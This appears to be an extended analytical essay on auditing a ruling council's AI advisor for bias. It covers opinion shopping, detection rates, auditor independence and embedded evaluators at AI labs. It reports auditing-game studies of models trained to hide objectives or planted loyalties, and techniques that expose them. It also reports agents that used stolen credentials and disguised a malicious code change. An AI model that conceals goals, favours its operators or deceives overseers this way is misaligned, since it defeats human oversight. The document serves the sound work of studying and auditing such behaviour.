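Auditors need the rejected candidates, the discarded answers, and the selection criteria, with proof that the council wrote the criteria before the first trial. They also need invoices, download records and server logs to check whether the council has disclosed every trial, including brief ones that seemed too minor to record.

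Suppose the council hands over 150 trial answers, and a typical answer used 6,000 tokens, including the question. That accounts for 900,000 tokens. If the developer's invoice for the month shows 4.2 million tokens, the council may have run another 550 trials that it didn't mention. It may also have used the model to draft letters, so the auditors should ask for the remaining conversations before they draw a conclusion.

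Models that the council downloads and runs on its own computers produce no such invoice. Auditors could check download histories and processor use instead, but a few dozen questions on a member's own laptop would be very hard to trace.

Written criteria for choosing an advisor help only if they are specific. "Sound judgement" could justify any choice, because the people choosing may judge an advisor sound when it agrees with them. Auditors can check a criterion such as "finds the most errors in these 40 draft laws".

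### Registration, random assignment and several advisors

The council could register its trial beforehand by giving an outside body the list of candidates, the criteria, the questions and the number of attempts. Baumann and colleagues recommend similar registration for research that uses language models, along with a report of every combination tried. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently and limit private variants, perhaps to three at a time.

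Registration makes it harder to hide the rejected candidates, but the council may still benefit from trying many. Gelbach finds that disclosure reduces the incentive to shop for experts but doesn't generally remove it. A court could go further and exclude testimony that a party found by shopping, but it would lose information, because several fully disclosed opinions can be more useful than one. For the same reason, the council's auditors would do better to publish all ten answers about the article than to allow only one.

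A bigger problem is that the council may not need to try many models. Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, objects that lawyers rarely pick experts at random. They know the experts' track records and can hire a friendly one on the first try. He cites a study of doctors who often testified about birth injuries, in which only 21% testified about equally often for plaintiffs and defendants. The political leanings of AI models are also public knowledge. A council could read which model is likely to agree, register only that one, test it once and disclose everything.

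Robertson's remedy takes the choice of expert away from the person who wants the opinion. An intermediary picks one at random from a list of competent experts and doesn't tell the expert which side is asking. A litigant who dislikes the resulting opinion can keep it private and hire an ordinary expert, but anyone who uses an opinion from the intermediary's process in court must disclose all the others they obtained that way.

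An outside body could list models that meet standards of competence and security, and a public lottery could pick one for the council. The same body could forward the council's questions to the model without saying who asked them. The lottery would remove the council's influence over the choice, but the chosen model could still lean toward the council by chance. With the scores in the earlier example, about one draw in six would pick a model that scores above 60. Every model on the list may also be too agreeable if developers release the versions that users like best.

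The council might also ignore an advisor it did not choose. The evidence from He and colleagues is fairly encouraging, because fact-checks changed people's trust in headlines even when the chatbot leaned the other way politically. The effect was weaker when such a chatbot confirmed a true headline that was also far from the person's politics. These were judgments about news stories, though, and a council may hold its founding ideology much more firmly.

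Litigants have a reason to accept a randomly chosen expert, since they need to convince a jury. Robertson and Yokum tested this in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* with 275 mock jurors who watched a staged malpractice trial. Robertson reports that blinding made experts more credible and improved results for the side that used them. A ruling group has no jury to convince, but members who favour the article may want to convince uneasy colleagues or a public that will have to live under it.

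Requiring several independently built advisors would make it harder to find agreement by luck. If each of three has a 20% chance of endorsing the article and their answers are independent, all three will endorse it less than 1% of the time. But if the council can ask each one ten times and keep the most favorable answer, it can collect three endorsements 71% of the time. The rule therefore needs to fix the number of attempts and require that every answer be published. The council also should not pick the three advisors. Even then, the advisors may share errors, as the models on a reference panel can.

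Forbidding the council to replace its advisor looks less promising, because it could protect an agreeable first choice. South Korea has at different times required companies to keep an auditor for three years and to change auditors after six. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) reports that companies required to keep an auditor they would have wanted to keep anyway were more likely to receive favourable opinions. It found no such benefit when companies had to change auditors. But it also cites a 2024 study that found less opinion shopping when companies had to keep their auditors and more when they had to change them, so the Korean evidence doesn't settle which rule is better.

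### Advisors that leaders trust

Leaders have good reasons to choose their own advisors. A council may want a model that can work in the country's language and apply its law, runs on secure computers and can interpret what the members mean by liberty. Members may also admit their doubts more readily to an advisor they trust than to one an outside body forced on them.

Research on auditing supports part of this objection. Choi and colleagues distinguish companies that switch because they honestly think their auditor is too strict from those that want an auditor who will yield to pressure. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) found that companies which avoided warnings by moving to another office of the same audit firm tended to be at low risk of bankruptcy, and later reported higher-quality earnings than companies whose attempts failed. Some of them were probably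 right to want a second opinion. But Choi and colleagues found lower audit quality and higher fees among American companies that changed auditors to get a better opinion, which fits the desire for an auditor who will yield.

Trust is a good reason to choose an advisor for drafting laws or planning a budget. It is a weaker reason when the council wants to know whether its own values are mistaken, since members may trust a model because it shares those values. Auditors can allow the choice and report how the chosen advisor's answers compare with those of the rejected candidates, so that nobody mistakes its agreement with the council for independent support. This resembles Robertson's compromise, which lets litigants keep a handpicked expert but not present that expert as unbiased.

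The council could also decide which advisor it trusts before learning whether that advisor agrees with it. Members could compare candidates, with the models' names hidden, on flood defences, court procedure and other subjects on which the ideology takes no position. They would commit to a choice before asking any candidate about the article. They could then put the article to both the chosen advisor and a second one drawn by lot, and read both answers before voting.

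## How much a clean report should reassure

Suppose the auditors have run all their tests on the council's advisor and found no bias toward the council. Whether the uneasy members can trust the advisor's four pages on the article depends on how often these auditors would have found a bias if there were one. A clean report should reassure the members if the auditors would have caught a bias nine times in ten, but hardly at all if they would have caught it only two times in ten.

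Nobody has measured how reliable a clean report on a ruling group's advisor is. The closest evidence comes from auditing games, in which researchers plant a behaviour in a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The detection rate is the share of these models in which the auditors find the planted behaviour.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran the best-known game of this kind. They invented 52 quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles and papers describing them. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the quirks. It also began to act on the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. They also trained it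 not to reveal this aim.

Four teams investigated the model. To pass, a team had to name the underlying cause and list more than 90% of the quirks.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but used only questions and data | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Questions only | No | Over 70 |

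Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, identified less than 15% of the quirks. It had some good clues, such as the model's average rating of 8.5 out of 10 for its own sycophancy. But the team could not rule out more ordinary explanations, such as someone having trained each odd habit separately. With the training data, it could have ruled out many of those explanations.

The other three teams all succeeded by finding the made-up documents, which were 0.01% of the 4.5 million texts they received. In its summary, Anthropic calls access to the training data crucial, but it also warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that there may be no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a real model. The council's engineers would be unlikely to leave behind a document describing how the advisor favours the council.

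### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the game repeatable by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 twice, once by training on conversations that showed it and once by training on documents that described it. They then trained one copy of each version to conceal the behaviour with a weaker method and another copy with a stronger one, which gave 56 models.

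The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It was told that someone had planted a behaviour. It could submit ten guesses at the end, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool has another model write the openings of up to 100 letters, memos and other texts, which the model under audit continues outside the usual chat format. The hardest group to audit was the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On these, the agent's success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

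The 58.0% success rate is probably too high for the council's case. The best tool succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. Since the four groups are the same size, it must have averaged about 31% on the other two, which had learned from conversations. The council's engineers would probably train an advisor on conversations too.

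Another limit is that the scores measure how often the right idea was anywhere among the agent's ten guesses. A real audit would still have to establish which guess was right, because the council would give little weight to an auditor who brought it ten accusations, nine of them wrong.

Success also varied widely with the behaviour. Using ordinary chat, the agent detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but deference to users' mistakes in only 17. When it could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, a program that acts out test scenarios with a model, it detected the deference in 41 audits. However, it then detected the concern for animals in only 37, apparently because it relied on the summaries and explored less.

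#### The model that praised one company's researchers

The AuditBench model most like a ruler's advisor is the contextual optimism model, which is always positive toward Anthropic's researchers. Auditors rarely discovered this behavior through ordinary chat, because they had to think of claiming to work at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped.

One black-box tool helped the auditing agent find the favouritism by having the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The model's concealment training had not covered that role, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations. Both versions had only the weaker concealment training.

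The council's auditors should try having the advisor play the user. If the engineers trained it on conversations with council members, it may write like a council member in that role. The trick would reveal nothing if the bias came from a system prompt added later, or if the training conversations never indicated who was speaking. In the second case, a comparison with the base model, like the one Kane and colleagues made, might work better.

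### Do auditors need the weights?

The two studies seem to conflict on how much white-box access helps. All three successful teams in the first study had the model's weights, but in AuditBench the white-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools. On the models with stronger concealment training, the white-box tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat.

Access to training data explains much of the difference. Team 3 never used the weights it had. It made the model begin its answers with a fake private note about what not to mention, and noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. It was about to search the training data for those words when another search, for an invented person's name, turned up the documents. Team 1 looked inside the model, but Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the data by meaning would have led to the same documents. AuditBench's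 agent had no training data to search, so it could not follow a clue from a model's internal activity to a text that explained it.

The agent also made poor use of the clues it had. When it audited a model that cheats on programming tests, one white-box tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have learned more. None of the agent's tools compared a model with its base, as the newer methods do. AuditBench is therefore not a good reason for the council's auditors to give up access to the weights, but if they have to bargain, they should insist on the training data first.

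A third study suggests that audits are weak when auditors can only question the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested five black-box techniques on models that secretly favoured one politician. The techniques never exposed the loyalty until the auditors knew which politician it was, and then they worked in 0–17% of attempts, depending on the technique and the model. A ruling group's auditors at least start out knowing whose views the advisor would favour.

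### What a clean report does to the odds

The uneasy members can combine a detection rate with their own suspicions. Let *b* be the chance of bias before the audit, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is how often the auditors report bias in an advisor that has none. Bayes' rule gives

chance of bias after a clean report = *b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

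If 300 of 1,000 advisors are biased, auditors with a detection rate of 58% would catch 174 of them and miss 126. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, they would also wrongly accuse 35 of the 700 unbiased advisors and clear the other 665. Of the 791 clean reports they issued, 126, or 16%, would be about biased advisors. A clean report would therefore lower the chance that an advisor is biased from 30% to 16%.

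The table repeats the calculation for the three AuditBench figures and adds the chance of bias after an adverse report, in which the auditors say they found bias.

| Detection rate | After a clean report | After an adverse report | After an adverse report, if false alarms are 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.0% | 16% | 83% | 55% |
| 35.5% | 23% | 75% | 43% |
| 22.2% | 26% | 66% | 32% |

At the lowest detection rate, a clean report hardly changes the chance that an advisor is biased. To bring that chance down to 5%, auditors would need to catch about 88% of biased advisors.

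Two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same report. An exile who began 70% sure that the advisor was biased would still be 51% sure after a clean report from the best of these auditors. A second clean report would bring the member who began at 30% down to about 8%, if the two audits missed biases independently. But two teams with the same tools would tend to miss the same things, as audits using ordinary chat kept missing the model that favoured Anthropic, so the second team should use different methods.

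How low the chance of biased advice needs to be depends on the decision. A 16% chance might be acceptable for a budget that the council will revise next year, but it seems far too high for a law that nobody may ever amend.

#### Where the 5% comes from

The 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption. AuditBench could not provide a measured rate, because every model in it had a planted behaviour and the agent had that information. An agent that must find a planted behaviour, and may guess ten times, would probably also flag a model that had none.

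An experiment on clinical prediction models, rather than language models, suggests how large the problem could be. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained 32 models to predict death or disability after a stroke. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left the other eight clean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times by querying it, without being told that any had planted flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models, or 96%.

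It also reported many other problems, including about 11 per audit that a program could check. Of these 1,089 checkable reports, 60% failed a test that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described something real but too small to count, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something the model did not contain. A stroke model is much simpler to question than an advisor, so neither the 96% nor the 15% will carry over directly, but false alarms are probably a risk in audits of advisors too.

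This assumption has little effect on how much a clean report should reassure. If the false-alarm rate were 20%, the chance of bias after a clean report would be 18% instead of 16% at the best detection rate. The assumption matters much more for an adverse report, as the last column of the table shows. With a 20% false-alarm rate and a 22.2% detection rate, an adverse report would leave the chance of bias almost unchanged, at 32%.

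### Why the detection rates may not carry over

The council's auditors would have several advantages over AuditBench's agent. They would know the council's views and could write questions about them. They might have the training data, the base model and weeks to work, while the agent had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens. Models far stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available to help them.

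Other differences point the opposite way. The council's auditors would not know whether there was anything to find. The planted behaviours also came from narrow training, which may make them easier to find, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses similar games to compare auditing tools, it is unclear whether the results apply to behaviours that nobody planted.

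Tests on models with planted behaviours may overstate or understate how well an audit would work on a real advisor. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined such models and found that training had often damaged their other abilities. Some could barely hold a conversation. Across 19 small models, one white-box tool recovered the planted behaviour more easily from models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Narrow training makes test models easier to audit than a real advisor, but this damage could make them harder to audit, at least with that tool.

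The best remedy is for auditors to measure their own detection and false-alarm rates. A separate team could take 80 copies of the base model, plant a bias toward an invented council in 40 of them, and give the other 40 harmless training of the same length. The auditors would then examine all 80 without knowing which were biased. If they found 26 of the 40 biases, their detection rate would be 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 78%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a clean report would lower a 30% chance of bias to between 9% and 18%. That range is still wide, but it would apply to the specific auditors, tools and kind of advisor involved.

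No such exercise would help with selection. Tests of the model give the same results whatever the council's reason for choosing it, so *d* equals *f* and the formula leaves the starting probability unchanged. A member who thought there was a 30% chance that the council had picked the model because it agreed with them should still think so after a clean test.

### When the auditors rely on AI agents

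A large audit produces more text than people can read, so auditors will want AI agents to read it. The investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face shows how this can go wrong. The three researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

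METR reports several errors by its analysis agents. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to take the side of whoever they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under an innocent description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers asked a second analysis agent to check, and it suggested that the first might have made the episode sound too worrying, since other agents had approved the change.

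In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calls the AI analysis "very credulous". Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who did most of the transcript work, wrote that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they studied, but still not easy to use for oversight. The team understood some of the most important events only on its last visit.

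Credulous auditing agents would be especially harmful in an audit of flattery. Much of what they would read is skilful argument for the council's views, and an agent that adopts the perspective of its material may conclude that the advisor was right. Agents can also see flattery where there is none. One of AuditBench's models grows more cheerful as a conversation continues, and the auditing agent mistook this for sycophancy even though it had read summaries that described the behaviour correctly.

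METR also could not rule out deliberate deception, though it noticed none. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The council's auditors should therefore avoid using the advisor's base model, or a closely related model, to judge the advisor.

The auditors have one great advantage over METR because their job is smaller. A council that consults its advisor 5,000 times a year might mention the article in a few hundred conversations, and people can read all of those. Agents could sort the rest, as long as a person reads every passage that supports a finding. The auditors could also give the agents some conversations twice, once as they happened and once with the ideology swapped for a rival's. If an agent objects to the second version but not the first, the auditors know it has picked up the council's point of view.

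METR does not regret using agents, because without them it could not have done the work in the time it had. But it judged that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. Auditors should report how much of the evidence a person has read.

### Wording the report

Company auditors usually choose between a few standard opinions. A clean opinion means they found no serious problem. A qualified opinion means they found none except in the matters they name, and an adverse opinion means they found the accounts materially wrong. If they could not see enough to judge, they give no opinion. The council's auditors could use the same scheme, as long as they also tell readers how good their tests are.

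Auditors should also disclose the terms of their work, because those terms can limit what they find. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident is a useful example. It discloses the limits that OpenAI set, and that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Mother Jones reports that under one of OpenAI's newer agreements, with the evaluator Apollo Research, OpenAI chooses which of its staff Apollo may speak to.

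A clean report might read like this, with invented figures:

> From 3 to 28 March we tested the advisor whose weights, system prompt, memory and search index match the fingerprints in the annex. We found no bias toward the council on the article or on the 60 related topics we list. On 400 questions, the advisor took the council's side 1 percentage point more often for council members than for exiles (95% interval: −4 to 6). We had set the failure threshold at 10 points. In practice audits of similar models, we found 26 of 40 biases that another team had planted, and we wrongly reported bias in 2 of 40 clean models. A reader who thought there was a 30% chance of bias before this audit should now think the chance is about 14%. We have read the answers of every model the council considered, and agreement with the council does not explain why it chose this one. The council set no limits on our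 questions and removed nothing important from this report. We did not assess whether the article is wise.

The auditors should not shorten this to "the advisor is unbiased", because the council would quote those four words and nothing else.

A qualified report has to explain what each gap means for the reader:

> We found no bias toward the council, but we could not check two things. First, the council kept no record of the other models it tried, so we cannot say whether it chose this advisor because the advisor agreed with it. Nobody should cite the advisor's support for the article as independent. Second, the council withheld 14 of the 212 conversations in which members discussed the article, so we do not know whether the advisor flattered members in those 14.

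If the council had withheld 150 of the 212 conversations, the auditors should have declined to give an opinion, because a report with a long list of exceptions would have let the council claim that it had passed with reservations.

An adverse report should give the finding first, then the cause if the auditors know it, and the period that it affects:

> The advisor is biased toward the council on the article. On 400 questions, it took the council's side 73% of the time for council members and 54% of the time for exiles, a gap of 19 points (95% interval: 14 to 24). When we removed the system prompt, the gap fell to 4 points. The council's staff introduced that prompt on 9 January, so members should not rely on what the advisor has told them about the article since then. We do not know whether anyone intended this effect. Our finding does not show that the article is unwise.

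### What to redo after an adverse report

The council should first postpone the vote. The auditors may be wrong, and the council could fairly ask a second team to repeat the tests, as long as it publishes both reports and does not keep hiring teams until one clears the advisor. Waiting a few months would do little harm compared with binding every later generation on bad advice.

The next step is to repair the advisor, and how to do that depends on the cause. The council can delete a slanted prompt or restore a version of the model from before the slanted training. If the council chose the advisor because it agreed with them, it should let an outside body choose the next one by lot. The auditors then need new questions for the retest, because the engineers have seen the old ones.

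Fixing the advisor does not correct the views that members formed while using it. They have spent months reading one-sided answers, and telling them so may do no more good than the warning banner that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested. The auditors should therefore give the members a list of the objections the advisor left out or played down, each with the conversation in which it should have come up. Members could then hear the best case against the article from people who believe it, such as the exiles, and put the omitted objections to the new advisor.

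Before this second round, each member should also write down privately which arguments persuaded them and where they first came across each one. A member who came to support the article because of something the advisor wrote in February has a specific belief to re-examine. A member who has supported it for twenty years has less to re-examine, but may have dropped a doubt when the advisor didn't take it seriously.

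The council should check its other decisions too. The prompt's history shows when the bias began, and the logs show what members asked after that date. If they consulted the advisor about school textbooks or the exiles' right to return, they should reopen those questions, starting with the decisions that are hardest to reverse.

Then the members should hold a new vote on the article, without treating any earlier vote as the default. They may well adopt it again. But if they adopted the article before the adverse report arrived, their own ban on amendments would stop them from correcting it. The council should therefore have the advisor audited before the vote, or delay the ban until the auditors have reported.

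## Who could appoint auditors that the rulers cannot dismiss

A council that expects an adverse report can cancel the auditors' visas before they finish writing it. Good tests are no defence against that, so auditors need protection from the people they audit. Five powers over an auditor matter:

- appointing, or choosing who the auditors are;
- paying them;
- admitting them, which covers what they see, whom they question and how long they stay;
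- censoring what they publish;
- dismissing them before they finish.

Keeping a single power over the auditors can be enough for rulers to spoil an audit. Suppose a foreign court appoints and pays the auditors, and only that court can dismiss them. If the ruling council still decides which conversations the auditors read, it can give them nothing to read until their term ends.

### Factories that could no longer choose their auditors

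Companies that need an audit usually appoint and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) took both powers away from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and measured the effect.

In 1996, the state's High Court had ordered yearly pollution audits. The plants hired the auditors, who had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. Even so, a plant could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

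The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system, and the other 240 stayed with the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, when plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
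- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved.

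Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without re-checks would leave auditors free to take bribes, and re-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. The plants also kept a little control over what auditors found, because they knew the dates of visits in advance and could run their filters harder on those days.

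The council's auditors could copy most of this, but a second team should repeat part of every audit. If each reading has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance that at least one of them is re-checked. The council's advisor may be audited only once, so a 20% chance of a re-check would be too low.

The bigger difference is that Gujarat's regulator backed the auditors and could cut off a plant's electricity. The experiment protected auditors from factories, but nobody tested whether they would have been as honest about the regulator. The council is more like the regulator than like a factory.

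### State auditors and inspectors general

National audit offices are a closer comparison, because they examine the government that created them. Their international association, INTOSAI, set standards for their independence in the Lima Declaration of 1977 and the Mexico Declaration of 2007. The Mexico Declaration asks for a law that governs how the head of the office is appointed and protects that person's tenure. It also says the office should have its own resources, unrestricted access to information, and the freedom to decide what it publishes and when. In 2011 the UN General Assembly encouraged states to apply these principles, but nobody can force a state to do so.

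A government can also get around such protections. In 2020 Ghana's president ordered the auditor-general, Daniel Domelevo, to take several months of accumulated leave, although the constitution protected Domelevo's tenure. The Supreme Court ruled the order unconstitutional in 2023, two years after Domelevo had left office.

The U.S. Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. The president appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission recommends candidates. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term and so has no reason to please anyone to win reappointment. The president cannot dismiss the Comptroller General. Congress can, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution, but the resolution must rest on a reason listed in the law, such as neglect of duty, and the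 president can veto it. Gene Dodaro served a full term from 2010 to December 2025, under presidents of both parties.

Inspectors general audit federal departments from the inside. The president can dismiss them for almost any reason, but the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress with a detailed explanation. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving that notice. Eight sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. She declined to reinstate the eight, reasoning that Trump could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

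The Supreme Court has since made it easier for presidents to dismiss officials. On 29 June 2026, it held by six votes to three that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The commission writes binding rules, judges cases and sues in federal court. The majority considered these executive powers, and held that anyone who uses them must answer to the president. Similar protections against dismissal at dozens of other agencies now look precarious. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of that institution's distinct history.

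The Court did not decide what this means for the Comptroller General or the inspectors general. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices created by Congress carry no executive power, but the examples reported in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) were courts and the Federal Reserve. The Comptroller General seems safer than the inspectors general, because in 1986 the Court treated the office as part of the legislative branch, and the office mostly investigates and reports.

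This suggests that an auditor who can only investigate and publish is easier to protect than one who can also give orders. The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress can still impose procedures, such as a minimum number of members present for a vote, and that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind. A constitution could similarly require the council to have an audit report before it votes on the article. The council could dismiss an auditor, but it would still need a report from someone before it could vote.

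### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two leading AI developers let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators look for dangerous behaviour in AI models and have nothing to do with rulers' values, but the terms they work under show which powers a strong organisation will agree to give up.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September that the company would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

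Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of the OpenAI pilot. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Power | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
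| Pay | Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its equity or depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
| Admit | Six people see roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
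| Censor | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| Dismiss | Access rests on Anthropic's own commitment | The pilot ends after six weeks; both sides intend a broader one in early 2027 |

Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

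*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes one of the less obvious restrictions on Apollo. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. METR's first task at OpenAI covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR had proposed. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The commentary also mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

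Both companies kept the power to appoint their auditors. They conceded the most on censorship. METR can publicly dispute a redaction, and Transluce will list every access request that OpenAI refused. Transluce can also take a dispute to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. With a fixed term, a company has little need to dismiss an auditor, because it can decline to arrange a second report if it dislikes the first.

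#### Objections to the arrangements

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

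Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and wondered why they had to, given Altman's promise. The three researchers had helped with METR's earlier investigation and may hold a grievance, but Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers fear Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor.

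METR's position at Anthropic has critics too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), written before the October terms came out, argued that METR was too small and too close to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams of examiners.

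Anthropic concedes that the comparison with banks is imperfect. Its terms partly address the objection about closeness, since METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. The objection about authority remains, because a bank cannot send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally.

These arrangements are probably more generous than a ruling group's would be, because both companies need customers and can be sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors. A council with nobody above it has less reason to make concessions.

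Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible when a company has a security flaw to fix, but it could ruin an audit of the council. If the council had 60 days to fix its advisor and planned to vote on the article in 30, the report would arrive after the vote. Auditors should agree to such a delay only if the council postpones the vote until the report is published.

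#### Who pays

Refusing a fee removes an obvious pressure on an evaluator, but one who needs free computing from the company or hopes to be invited back still has something to lose. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently explore alternatives to payment by the audited party. They also want standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop for lenient terms, and waiting periods for people who move between a company and its auditor in either direction.

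Outside money helps. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But donors can have interests too. If the council's rivals funded its auditors, members would have a fair reason to distrust the result. A fund would be easier to defend if it had many small contributors, or if it received all its money years before anyone knew which group it would audit.

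### Possible appointers

Several institutions could take some of the five powers away from a ruling group. None of them can take all five.

| Appointer | Appoint and pay | Admit | Censor | Dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature or court | Can do both if it controls its own budget | Can order access, but someone must enforce the order | Can publish the report itself | Protects auditors until the group dissolves or replaces it |
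| Rivals who audit each other | Each side chooses and pays its own team | Each side grants access to get access | Each side publishes | Expelling one team costs the group its own access |
| Foreign or international body | Can do both | Needs the group's consent | Can publish abroad | The group can expel auditors but not replace them |
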